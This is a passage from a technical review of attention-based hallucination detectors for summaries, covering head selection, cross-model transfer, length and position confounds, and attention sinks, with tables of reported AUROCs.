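A detector can also drop the less useful heads. Matys and colleagues tried several selection rules. One keeps heads whose score correlates with the labels. Another adds a feature made of random numbers and keeps the heads that get a larger weight than that feature. They point out that Chuang and colleagues tested only small subsets, up to 10% of the heads, and only on annotated spans, whereas they themselves test on eight-token windows.

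These are some of their AUROCs for detectors trained on question answering and tested on two collections of news summaries:

| Model | Heads kept | XSum | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 0.582 | 0.697 |
| | 48% | 0.670 | 0.710 |
| | 20% | 0.638 | 0.739 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 0.687 | 0.720 |
| | 19% | 0.685 | 0.708 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 100% | 0.651 | 0.633 |
| | 20% | 0.660 | 0.663 |
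| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 0.637 | 0.590 |
| | 50% | 0.625 | 0.609 |
| | 20% | 0.583 | 0.634 |

Matys and colleagues conclude that the best results need around half of the heads or more, but that 10% to 20% is enough for some tasks. In the table, a fifth of the heads does about as well as all of them, and sometimes better. The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose which selection rules to report by performance on the test sets. The remaining heads may still carry information, since a few heads can stand in for the rest when they are all strongly correlated.

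The Llama 2 and Gemma figures use source mass. For Llama 3.1 and Phi, the best measure was instead the Jensen-Shannon distance between each head's attention over the source and the average attention of all heads in its layer. The distance is zero when the head's distribution matches the average. Matys and colleagues found that in most datasets it was larger for supported text, so the heads differed more from one another when the text was supported. For these two models, the most useful information was in the differences between heads, which averaging removes.

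Like *AggTruth*, *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* selects heads. Its detector for factual errors in question answering ranks them by KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and uses only the top ones.

### Retrieval heads and learned attribution

Research on how models find information in long texts gives a more direct reason to expect that few heads matter. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024), by Wu, Wang and colleagues, identifies heads that copy text from the context. It uses the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which researchers hide a short passage (the needle) in a long, irrelevant text and ask the model a question that the passage answers.

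The 2026 paper *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) sets out how the method scores a head. A head retrieves a token if the model writes that token while the head's largest attention weight is on the same token in the needle. If g is the set of tokens that the head retrieves in one test and k is the set of tokens in the needle, then

retrieval score = average over tests of |g ∩ k| / |k|

A head that retrieves half of the needle in every test scores 0.5. Unlike source mass, the score requires the attention to be on the token the model writes, so a head that puts 0.9 of its attention on the wrong part of the source scores 0.

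Wu and colleagues found retrieval heads in every long-context model they examined, but these made up less than 5% of all heads. In a model with 1,024 heads, that is at most 51. If the source mass of all 51 fell from 0.9 to 0.1, the average over all heads would drop by only about 0.04, so the score would barely change even if the model's main copying mechanism failed completely.

Using only the retrieval heads would avoid this dilution, but the retrieval score counts only literal copying. If the article says "two million euros" and the summary says "€2m", a head that attends to the right phrase gets no credit. A summary that rephrases its source may therefore depend on heads that this test misses. In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues instead choose heads by how much attention they direct from the question to the relevant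 text in a handful of examples from real tasks. This method suits question answering better than summarisation, because an instruction to summarise usually doesn't name a particular fact to look for.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, introduces AT2, a method that learns how much each head should count instead of choosing heads by one kind of behaviour. They consider plain averaging unreliable for finding which earlier tokens influenced the output. AT2 learns from ablations, in which one removes part of the source and measures how the model's output changes. For instance, deleting "Work will start in May" from the Arden article should make the model much less likely to write "May". AT2 learns to combine the heads' attention weights to predict the effects of such deletions. After training, it needs only the attention weights, and its attributions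 are about as good as those of methods that require far more computation.

Lookback Lens also learns a weight for each head, but from labels that mark text as supported or unsupported. AT2 needs no such labels because it learns from how the model responds to deletions. Its weights therefore show which heads best reveal influence, which is not quite the same as support, since a sentence in the article can influence a summary that misreports it.

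### Why the weights don't carry over to another model

Head weights learned on one model may remain useful after further training of that model. Wu and colleagues found that chat versions and versions trained on longer texts use the same retrieval heads as the base model. But nothing in training makes head 13 of one model do the same job as head 13 of a separately trained model. A layer multiplies each head's output by that head's block of a matrix and adds up the results, so swapping two heads along with their blocks leaves the model's output unchanged.

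Bar-Shalom and colleagues compared matched heads in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. Both models described a restaurant that is closed on Mondays as open from Monday to Sunday. At the word "Sunday", head 13 of layer 30 had a lookback ratio near the maximum in Llama-2-7B and near zero in Mistral-7B. Across all 1,024 pairs of matched heads, the correlation between the two models' ratios was 0.04. They repeated the comparison for 104 unsupported words that the two models had in common, 15 of them from summaries. The correlation averaged 0.07 and never exceeded 0.19.

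One remedy is to learn a mapping between one model's heads and another's. Chuang and colleagues wanted to use a detector trained on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has 1,024 heads, on the 13-billion-parameter version, which has 1,600. They ran both models on text generated by the smaller one and used linear regression to predict the smaller model's lookback ratios from the larger model's. With this mapping, the detector trained on question answering reached an AUROC of 0.735 on summaries, compared with 0.840 for one trained directly on the larger model. The mapping needs no labels from the new model, but it requires running both models on the same text, and these two models come from the same family.

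Bar-Shalom and colleagues tried a mapping that doesn't require shared text. It pairs layers by relative depth, then pairs the heads within them whose mean lookback ratios are most similar. The match is rough, because two heads can have the same mean and do different things. Their own detector, LEMON, avoids matching altogether. Its output doesn't change when the heads within a layer are reordered, a property called permutation invariance.

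They trained each detector on five models and tested it on a sixth, rotating so that each of six models was held out once. Averaging the six results on summaries gives these AUROCs:

| Detector | Mean AUROC on summaries |
|---|---|
| Lookback Lens, heads matched by position | 0.52 |
| Lookback Lens, heads matched by mean ratio | 0.57 |
| Token probability, without training | 0.61 |
| LEMON, mixing information between heads | 0.65 |
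| LEMON, treating each head separately | 0.66 |

Head weights are almost useless on a new model if the detector matches heads by position, and the rough matching recovers little. LEMON does better, but it also uses the probability the model gave to each token, so it isn't purely an attention method. Averaged over summaries and two other tasks, the version that treats heads separately scored 0.694 with these probabilities and 0.656 without them. A network given only the probabilities scored 0.645. When Bar-Shalom and colleagues replaced the permutation-invariant design with ordinary network layers, the score fell to 0.587.

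A plain average is also permutation-invariant, which gives some support to Yan and colleagues' claim that it carries over between architectures. In a separate experiment, Bar-Shalom and colleagues predicted whether a jailbreak, a prompt designed to extract harmful content, would succeed. One of their baselines was attention from the last prompt token to the instructions, averaged over all layers and heads. It was a weak predictor, with a mean AUROC of 0.585 on unseen models, but it did better than two trained detectors that depend on the order of a model's internal features, which scored 0.501 and 0.472. LEMON's better version scored 0.650. However, predicting jailbreaks is a different task from detecting unsupported summaries.

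LEMON also averages over heads and layers, but only near the end. In the version that treats heads separately, it applies the same small network to each head's attention and then averages the results. This can preserve changes that a plain average hides. In the earlier example, 20 heads fall from 0.9 to 0.1 while 32 others rise by 0.5, say from 0.2 to 0.7. The average stays the same, but the number of heads above 0.8 drops from 20 to zero. A network that responds strongly only to values above 0.8 would detect the change wherever in the model those heads are.

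If 20 heads fell from 0.9 to 0.1 while 20 others rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the set of values would stay the same, so even this method would miss the change when applied to a single token. Detecting it requires tracking each head from token to token, which LEMON does partly with a component that compares a head's attention across the whole response. Removing that component lowered the score only from 0.694 to 0.689, though other parts of LEMON still pass some information between tokens.

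## How do the lengths of the source and the summary change the score?

A token's score depends on N, the number of tokens in the source, and n, the number of summary tokens written so far, neither of which indicates whether the source supports the token. One token can therefore score lower than another just because it comes later in the summary or because its source is longer.

### How length alone moves each score

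Consider a head that spreads its attention evenly over the source and the summary so far, leaving the template aside for simplicity. Every position gets a weight of 1/(N + n), so

source mass = N / (N + n)

The length baseline is the source mass of a head that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens, regardless of content. With a source of 1,000 tokens, it falls from 0.99 after 10 summary tokens to 0.67 after 500, even if the source supports the whole summary equally well. The lookback ratio of the same head stays at 0.5, because source and summary tokens get equal attention on average.

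The bias runs the other way in a head that always puts 0.6 of its attention on the source, 0.3 on the summary and 0.1 on the template. Its source mass never changes. But more and more summary tokens share the 0.3, so each gets less on average and the lookback ratio rises:

| Summary tokens so far | Even attention: source mass | Even attention: lookback ratio | Fixed shares: source mass | Fixed shares: lookback ratio |
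|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 500 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

A longer source also changes both scores. After 100 summary tokens, increasing the source length from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens lowers the fixed-share head's lookback ratio from 0.17 to 0.04 and raises the even head's source mass from 0.91 to 0.98.

Because of these shifts, a fixed threshold would raise false alarms late in the summary for source mass and early in the summary for the lookback ratio. With the 1,000-token source, a rule that flags any source mass below 0.7 would flag every token after about the 430th in the even head. A rule that flags any lookback ratio below 0.3 would flag roughly the first 210 tokens in the fixed-share head.

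ClinTrace's groundedness score, the averaged attention on the most-attended source sentence, shrinks as the source grows. If attention is spread evenly over N source tokens and n summary tokens, a 25-token sentence gets 25/(N + n). After 100 summary tokens, that is 0.023 for a 1,000-token source and 0.005 for a 5,000-token source. This gap is about as large as the gap Yan and colleagues found between right and wrong citations in HuatuoGPT's summaries.

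None of these scores can be compared across positions or documents without a correction. The right correction depends on whether real attention heads spread their attention evenly or keep fixed shares.

### What real heads do

Mathematics sets only a loose limit. Softmax is the step that turns query-key scores into weights. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if the scores stay within fixed bounds, the weight on any one position must eventually shrink in proportion to the number of positions. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, derives a limit for a whole prompt. If the prompt has P tokens and i more tokens follow it, then

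share of attention on the prompt ≤ e^Δ · P / (P + i)

where Δ is the gap between the largest and smallest scores the head computes at that step. If all scores are equal, e^Δ is 1 and the limit is the length baseline. Xiang measured the gap in Pythia-160m, a small open model. Before training, the median was about 2, which keeps the prompt's share within seven to ten times the baseline. After training, it was 17 to 18 in layers 1 to 3 and larger still in deep layers. Since e^17 is about 24 million, the limit for a 1,000-token source would start to bind only after some 24 billion tokens. A trained head can thus keep a fixed share of its attention on the source throughout any real summary, and only measurement can show whether it does.

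In most measurements, the share of attention on the source falls as the output grows. Matys and colleagues write that the share on the passage falls because attention has more tokens to cover. *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation* (Tian and Zhang, 2024) measured the share of last-layer attention on the user's prompt in five models that write code, and it fell as the code grew longer. A measure based on gradients gave similar results. Length alone would produce much of such a decline, because descriptions of programming tasks are often short. With a prompt of 150 tokens, the length baseline is 0.94 after 10 tokens of code and 0.23 after 500.

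In *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) padded the input with neutral filler and kept the question and the evidence the same. They tracked the last layer's attention, averaged over heads, to a fixed slice at the start of the prompt. With 1,446 tokens of context it was near zero for all 60 steps, and with 192 it was much higher. But attention spread evenly over the context would also have cut the slice's share about sevenfold, because the slice stays the same size while the text around it grows. Low attention to the prompt had an AUROC of 0.31 as a detector of severely repetitive text, which is worse than guessing, so the repetitive outputs tended to have more attention on the prompt. Repetition is a different failure from lack of support, but the result shows that attention to the prompt can fall without predicting a failure.

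The decline can be abrupt. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) follows one head of Llama 2 7B through 12 conversations and tracks the share of its attention that goes to the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a chat. The share dropped sharply between turns and stayed roughly level within them. If the head had spread its attention evenly over all tokens, the share would have fallen a little with each new one. A model normally writes a summary in a single turn, so the share may fall less over a summary than even attention would predict.

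Some of the decline may reflect a real loss of influence. Xiang placed the same human-written text after pairs of different prompts and measured how far apart the model's internal vectors remained. In the deeper layers of trained models, the difference after t tokens shrank roughly as t to the power of −0.55 to −0.7, so doubling the length of the text reduced it by about a third. In a model at an early stage of training, raising the prompt's query-key scores enough to cancel the dilution stopped the decay. However, the prompts were at most about 30 tokens long and the text that followed was unrelated to them, so the results may not carry over to summarising, where each part of the text should depend on the source.

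A longer source can also spread attention more thinly across its own tokens. Suppose one source token matches the query with a score 7 points above all the others. Since e^7 is about 1,100, that token gets about half the attention among 1,000 tokens, a tenth among 10,000 and a hundredth among 100,000. The source as a whole can keep the same mass while that token loses almost all its weight. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) calls this attention fading, and *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes models' failures to find relevant documents in very large inputs to it. As a remedy, both papers study multiplying the query-key scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of positions, which widens the gap between the best match and the rest as the input grows. The 2026 paper also tries adding a learned constant to the softmax denominator,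 after which the weights no longer sum to 1. Source mass in such a model can fall because the constant takes up weight, even if the summary takes none.

### Errors near the end of long summaries

Models make more errors near the end of a summary, so a drift in the score does more than add noise, which is all it would do if errors were evenly spread. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) asked four models to summarise Wikipedia articles of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. For the long summaries, they requested about 30% of the article's length, from 200 words for the shortest articles to 2,000 for the longest. A language model split each summary sentence into short single claims, and an entailment model compared every claim with each source sentence and kept the highest score. The researchers divided each summary into five equal parts and averaged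 the scores in each.

The table averages their results over the eight article lengths. The last column is a rough estimate of how well position alone would detect unsupported content. It treats each score as the fraction of supported content in that fifth of the summary, and ranks later fifths as more suspect:

| Model | 1st fifth | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Last fifth | AUROC of position alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
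| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.49 |

(The main text of the paper prints the GPT-4o mini figures under Llama's name. The averages here follow its appendix, where the same Llama figures appear in two tables.)

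Three of the four models do worst in the last fifth, but Mistral shows no such drop. Yang and colleagues also found that Llama 3.1 scored lower at the end of its summaries of scientific papers and government reports. Short summaries of 100 to 200 words show the pattern too, usually more weakly. The scoring method may exaggerate it, because it checks each claim against one source sentence at a time. A closing sentence that draws together several parts of the article could score low even if the article supports it.

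Closing sentences don't fully explain the low scores at the end of summaries. On news articles of about 2,000 tokens, scores for human-written reference summaries dipped in the middle and recovered at the end, while scores for Llama's summaries fell below 0.6 in the final part. Yang and colleagues suspect that models attend more and more to their own text. They found that in Llama 3.1 the last sentence of a summary had nearly four times the attention weight of the first and middle sentences, while in Mistral the three were similar. The two models' long summaries of 7,000-token articles had about the same average length, 834 and 794 words, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. This fits the idea that attention contributes to late errors, but the two models differ in many other ways.

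Summarising the article in chunks of 2,048 tokens and merging the results nearly removed the drop. For 7,000-token articles, the last fifth rose from 0.64 to 0.75, leaving it 2 points below the average of the rest instead of 10. Shorter inputs reduce dilution, but merging also gives the model a second pass over its material, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

Any score that falls with position will look somewhat predictive on such data, even if it is unrelated to support. The table's estimates suggest that this advantage is small for tokens within long summaries. Matys and colleagues reported AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.74 on news summaries. An advantage of 0.03 to 0.05 would be a large part of the gap between chance (0.50) and 0.58, but a much smaller part of the gap between chance and 0.74.

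The problem is much larger when the label applies to the whole summary. If each sentence has a 5% chance of being unsupported, a 3-sentence summary has a 14% chance of containing an error and a 20-sentence summary has a 64% chance. If attention is spread evenly over all tokens and the source has 1,000 tokens, the average source mass is 0.95 over a 100-token summary and 0.81 over a 500-token one. Ranking by this average would mark the longer summary as more suspect, which would usually be correct even though the average doesn't measure support.

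Real data show the same dependence on length. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that, in a dataset with widely varying response lengths, hallucinations appeared in 27% of the shortest fifth of one model's responses and 85% of the longest fifth. Tian and Zhang found that code that failed its tests had an average length of 622, compared with 390 for code that passed, and the gap remained within each level of difficulty. They take this as a sign that diluted attention causes errors, but longer programs also have more places where errors can occur.

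### Separating support from position

The simplest check is to give a detector nothing but position and see how well it does. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, did this for models that describe images. They took captions of 5,000 photographs by six models and tried to detect mentions of objects that were not in the picture. One of the methods they tested sums the attention on the image, which is the visual counterpart of source mass. These are some of the AUROCs:

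| Detector | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Qwen3VL-8B | Mean of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention on the image | 0.814 | 0.793 | 0.813 |
| Attention on the caption so far | 0.834 | 0.771 | 0.812 |
| Token position | 0.832 | 0.739 | 0.797 |
| Token position divided by caption length | 0.846 | 0.742 | 0.805 |

On average, position does almost as well as attention, and for LLaVA it does better. For Qwen3VL, attention does clearly better, so in that model it carries some information that position doesn't.

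The attention score and a position baseline could track the same errors independently, so a good baseline does not prove that the score measures position. Chen and colleagues therefore changed position directly. They took objects mentioned in the fifth sentence or later, deleted all the earlier sentences and recomputed the scores. Deletion removes content as well as length, so in a second version they replaced those sentences with text that contained no information about the image. The difference between the two versions isolates the effect of position, which accounted for about 93% of the change in the image-attention score and 98% of the change in the score based on the caption so far. They also describe a prompt that led to errors earlier in the caption. With that prompt, the performance of the methods that depended on position fell nearly to chance.

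Summaries may be less affected than captions. Position alone reached about 0.80 on captions, but the figures from Yang and colleagues imply only about 0.55 within long summaries. Someone could easily repeat the deletion experiment on summaries by removing the first half of each one and rescoring the second half against the same source.

Comparing tokens at matched positions requires no new text. It involves sorting tokens into groups with similar N and n and computing the AUROC within each group, where length can contribute little. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) does something similar for a detector that isn't based on attention, and reports AUROCs of 0.955 to 0.980 within four groups of outputs of similar length and 0.865 for the longest tenth. Differences in length therefore do not explain that detector's success.

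Another option is to include length as a covariate, by fitting one model with length alone and another with length and the score, to see what the score adds. On chest X-ray reports, *HalluCXR* (2026) finds an AUROC of 0.843 for length alone and 0.858 after adding the model's confidence and two features of the question, a gain of only 0.015. Length alone can also match or beat other scores when answers are short. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), which covers question answering, the length of Mistral's answers had a mean AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.635 for perplexity and 0.694 for Eigenscore, a more elaborate detector. Eigenscore's values had a correlation of 0.89 with answer length.

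*The First Token Knows* (2026) instead computes the correlation between a confidence score and answer length after removing the effect of correctness from both. The correlation fell nearly to zero on one dataset, but stayed at about −0.17 for two of three models on another. This tests whether the score depends on length among equally correct answers, but doesn't show how much the score would add if the length were already known.

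Correcting the score itself is harder. Dividing source mass by the length baseline gives 1 at every position for a head with even attention, as it should. For the head with a fixed source mass of 0.6, the corrected value climbs from 0.61 after 10 summary tokens to 0.90 after 500, so the division creates a drift that wasn't there before. The lookback ratio has the same weakness, because it already contains a correction of this kind:

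lookback ratio / (1 − lookback ratio) = (m(S) / m(G)) / (N / n)

The right-hand side is the actual ratio of source attention to summary attention, divided by the ratio that even attention would give. This removes the effect of length only in heads whose attention to each text grows in proportion to its number of tokens. Fitting a correction to each head would avoid this problem. One could use ordinary text to fit a line relating the logarithm of m(S)/m(G) to the logarithm of N/n, then score each token by its distance from that line. The slope would be 1 for a head that spreads its attention evenly and 0 for a head that gives the source and summary fixed shares of its attention.

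Matys and colleagues let their classifier correct for the decline. Because the decline affects source mass in particular, they add the passage's length as a percentage of the total input at each step as a feature. Apart from the instructions and template, this is the length baseline. A logistic regression can use it to offset the expected decline in source mass. But within one document the percentage falls with every token, so the classifier can also use it to infer a token's position and learn to treat later text as more likely to be unsupported. They report no results without this feature and no baseline that uses position alone, so it's unclear how much of AggTruth's performance comes from attention.

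Lookback Lens has no such feature, but it may still learn position. If a head's shares are fixed, its lookback ratio depends only on N and n, so the ratio also indicates position. If errors gather late in the training texts, a high ratio in such a head goes with unsupported text, and the classifier gives the head a negative weight. This is another possible reason for the negative weights that Chuang and colleagues attribute to consistency with earlier text. Their main comparison tests Lookback Lens against entailment models and classifiers that use the model's internal vectors, but not against a classifier that uses only position. A classifier trained on N and n alone, with the same labels and the same eight-token windows, would show how much of Lookback Lens's AUROC could come from position.

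## Does a large attention weight mean that much content was passed on?

An attention head's output is a sum of value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight, so a position's contribution depends on its value vector as well as its weight. If the value vector is very small, the position contributes almost nothing even when it receives most of the head's attention. Source mass and related measures use the weight alone to measure how much a position contributes.

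### Weights and value vectors

After a head adds up its weighted values, a matrix W converts the result to the size of vector that the layer works with. Applying the matrix to each value before adding gives the same result, so one can write

output = Σᵢ aᵢ fᵢ, where fᵢ = vᵢ W

The length of aᵢ fᵢ shows how much position *i* adds. Suppose a head puts 0.6 of its attention on a position whose transformed value *f* has length 0.1, and 0.4 on positions whose transformed values have length 1.0. The first position adds 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and the others together add 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.40. The first position supplies 0.06 / 0.46, or about 13%, of the summed lengths, although it has 60% of the attention.

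Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed this measure in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. They called it norm-based analysis because a vector's length is known as its norm. They applied it to BERT, a model that encodes text instead of generating it. Separator tokens, full stops and commas received large attention weights but contributed little once the lengths were included. For separators, the weight and the length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two tended to cancel. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06.

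Lengths also varied among ordinary words, and rarer words tended to have longer vectors (rank correlation 0.69). Attention weights were much less closely related to rarity (correlation 0.28). If the same held in a summariser, equal weights on "the" and "May" in the Arden article would not mean equal contributions.

Later work found a similar pattern in large decoders, mostly at the first token. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, measured Llama 3 8B and found that the first token's value vectors were much shorter than the average of the others. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, examined a head in Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the first token of the text. In their example, the first token had the shortest value vector and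 the apostrophe the longest. When the previous token is not an apostrophe, the head therefore passes on almost no content, even though its weights still sum to 1.

Length is still an imperfect measure of contribution because it ignores direction. Two vectors of length 1 that point in opposite directions cancel out if they have equal weights, even though their lengths sum to 2. A long vector may also point in a direction that hardly affects the choice of the next word.

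### Where attention sinks come from

An attention sink is a position that receives much attention but supplies little content. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term. The paper attributes sinks to the softmax, which forces a head's attention weights to sum to 1 even when no earlier token is useful to the head. In this explanation, the excess attention tends to go to the first tokens because every later position can attend to them.

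Their experiments suggest that the content of these tokens hardly matters. When Llama 2 13B could use only the most recent 1,024 tokens of a book, its perplexity was 5,158 (lower means better prediction). Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 reduced it to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60.

Gu and colleagues found support for the softmax explanation when they trained models of up to a billion parameters with a form of attention whose weights need not sum to 1. Sinks did not appear in these models. Barbero and colleagues add a reason why sinks are useful. Each layer mixes information between positions, and too much mixing would make the positions hard to tell apart. A head that attends to the first token mixes very little. Barbero's team predicted stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, and found both.

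Both groups counted the heads whose average attention on the first token exceeds a threshold:

| Model | Threshold | Heads above it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.3 | 92% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.3 | 97% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.8 | 78% |

Training the Llama models further for chat changes these figures little. The figures are large, but they tend to fall as the text gets longer, so they don't apply directly to a summary of a long article. Barbero and colleagues found that in a typical prompt, almost 80% of Llama 3.1 405B's attention goes to the first token, leaving about 20% for everything else. Sinks probably help explain why ClinTrace's most-attended source sentence gets only about 2% of the averaged attention.

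### What a sink does to the score

Suppose a head is mostly idle while the model chooses one token and more active while it chooses another. The sink is the first token, which lies outside the source:

| | Idle | Active |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the first token | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Weight on the source | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Weight on the summary so far | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| First token counted as context | 0.92 | 0.76 |
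| First token left in the denominator (source mass) | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| First token excluded (renormalised mass) | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The score falls, triples or stays the same from the idle token to the active one, depending only on how the first token is treated. Papers that report "attention to the context" without specifying how they treat the first token could therefore differ on the direction of an effect even if their models behaved identically.

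Counting the first token as context is the hardest choice to defend. The first token can't attend to later tokens, so its value vectors are the same whatever article follows. Even if they were long, they could not contain any information from the article.

Of the other two treatments, renormalised mass shows how a head divides its useful attention between source and summary, while source mass also reflects whether the head is active at all. Activity is relevant for a head that copies from the source, since an idle copying head suggests that the model isn't copying. But the activity of the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B depends on punctuation and has nothing to do with support. A plain average over heads mixes both kinds of head.

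Sinks can also lie inside the source, and none of the three treatments corrects for this. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work that found sinks at no fixed position, on words with little meaning. If the prompt starts with the article and the software adds no start marker, the sink can be the article's first word.

Suppose a head puts 0.5 of its attention on a line break in the article, 0.1 on the rest of the article and 0.4 elsewhere, so that source mass is 0.60. If the line break's transformed value has length 0.1 and all others have length 1.0, the source supplies only 0.15 / 0.55, or 27%, of the summed attention-weighted lengths. In such a head, the sentence next to the line break could also look like the best-supported one. Sinks can't have determined many of ClinTrace's citations, though, since these were largely correct. A delimiter inside the source may also carry content because, unlike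 the first token of the prompt, it can gather information from the sentence before it.

Spare attention can also move onto the source when the model cannot attend to the usual sink. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) measured this in Gemma 4 with questions about images. In layers with sliding-window attention, the question tokens could not reach the text before a large image, and they put 51% to 60% of their attention on the image. When a smaller version of the image brought the earlier text within the window, the image's share fell to between 14% and 19%, and the earlier text received 37% to 49%. The smaller image had only a quarter as many tokens, which could explain some of the drop, but much of the attention on the large image had been spare attention that could not reach the earlier text. A long article that pushes the start of the prompt out of the window could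 raise source mass in the same way.

### Correcting the weights

One remedy is to normalise within the source. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations*, divide each context token's weight by the total weight on the context:

rⱼ = aⱼ / Σ aᵢ, summed over the context positions i

They do this because attention on delimiters and other tokens outside the context adds noise. A logistic regression trained on the ratios of all heads distinguished context tokens that contained the correct answer from other context tokens. It reached an average AUROC above 0.99 on question-answering datasets it had not been trained on, and above 0.96 with only 100 training examples.

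This high figure doesn't mean that the ratios can detect unsupported text, because the classifier judged tokens in the context rather than the output, and its examples came from cases where the context had led the model to the right answer. Normalising within the context also makes the ratios sum to 1 at every step, as in the old cross-attention models, so the score doesn't reflect the total attention on the source, and a sink inside the source still receives some of the normalised attention.

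Huang and colleagues use the ratios to steer the model. When the model is uncertain about the next token, their method raises the probability of likely candidates that also appear among the context tokens in use. Exact matches with the correct answer rose by 17.67% for base models but only 2.25% for instruction-tuned models, which are closer to the models people use for summaries.

Another remedy is to replace each weight with the length of its contribution:

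value-weighted source share = Σ aᵢ‖fᵢ‖ over the source / Σ aᵢ‖fᵢ‖ over all positions

This measure gives little weight to sinks with short vectors, wherever they are. Idle heads also count for little if one sums the numerator and the denominator over all heads before dividing, whereas a plain average gives them full weight. The extra computation should be modest, because ‖fᵢ‖ is one number per head and position and can be reused for every later token. In a German-to-English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues matched translated words to their source words better with contribution lengths than with weights alone. That supports using the measure to locate the relevant source word, but doesn't test whether it detects unsupported text.

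Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *TPA*, go further and divide the probability of each generated token among seven sources. Their method works in three steps:

1. At each stage of the network, it computes the probability that the model's unfinished internal vector would give to the token. The change across each attention step and each feed-forward network (the second network in every layer) is that component's contribution. Together with the initial embedding and the final normalisation step, these contributions add up exactly to the token's final probability.
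2. It divides each attention step's contribution among the heads, in proportion to exp(z), where z is how much the head's output directly adds to the token's score before the softmax.
3. It divides each head's part among the user's query, the retrieved context, the tokens generated so far and the current token, in proportion to the raw attention weights.

The last step reintroduces the sink problem because Lu and colleagues start the query at position 1, so attention on the first token counts as attention on the query. The second step makes this worse, because a head that adds nothing to the token's score still gets a factor of exp(0) = 1. Suppose one of 32 heads in a layer copies from the source and adds 2 to the score, for a factor of 7.4. The other 31 add nothing and put 0.8 of their attention on the first token. The copying head gets only 7.4 / 38.4, or 19%, of the layer's contribution,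 although only it raised the score, and about 65% goes to the query through the sink. Using aᵢ‖fᵢ‖ instead of the raw weights in the third step would assign less to the sink, but the idle heads would still get 81% of the contribution.

A trained classifier can learn to allow for such distortions, and TPA uses one. It averages the seven contributions separately for nouns, numbers and other parts of speech, which gives 126 features. Lu and colleagues tested it on RAGTruth, a collection of model outputs that includes summaries, labelled for content that the supplied text doesn't support. In each case the best rival by AUROC was NoVo, a detector based on the norms of attention heads:

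| Model | TPA | NoVo |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.787 | 0.761 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.868 | 0.851 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.821 | 0.826 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.910 | 0.842 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.824 | 0.792 |

TPA's gains are mostly small, and not all of them come from tracing attention to the source. Removing the final normalisation step's contribution lowered the F1 score for Llama 3 8B by 5.83%. Separating the parts of speech improved F1 by 1.8% to 4.6% over a plain average of the seven contributions. The signals also differ between models. For numbers, a large contribution from the final normalisation step suggested hallucination in Llama 2 7B but suggested that the text was supported in Llama 2 13B.

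Methods that judge a contribution by its direct effect on the next word can also miss source content that matters to later layers. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) studied the "dark space", a set of directions in the model's internal vectors that barely affect next-word scores. Earlier work had found that the first token's vector lies almost entirely in this space, which lets it act as a sink without disturbing the output. Kuleshova and colleagues left the first token alone and shuffled the dark components of the other positions in four middle layers of Qwen3-8B. When the model was given passages that contradict well-known facts, the rate at which it preferred the passage's answer fell from 88% to 22% on one dataset, while its recall of stored facts hardly changed.

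### Sinks as a sign of hallucination

A detector can look for unusual sinks instead of correcting for them. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, by Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, introduces SinkProbe. For each head, SinkProbe computes the average attention each token receives from the tokens after it. It keeps the few largest values, without recording which tokens they belong to, and passes the values from all heads to a logistic regression.

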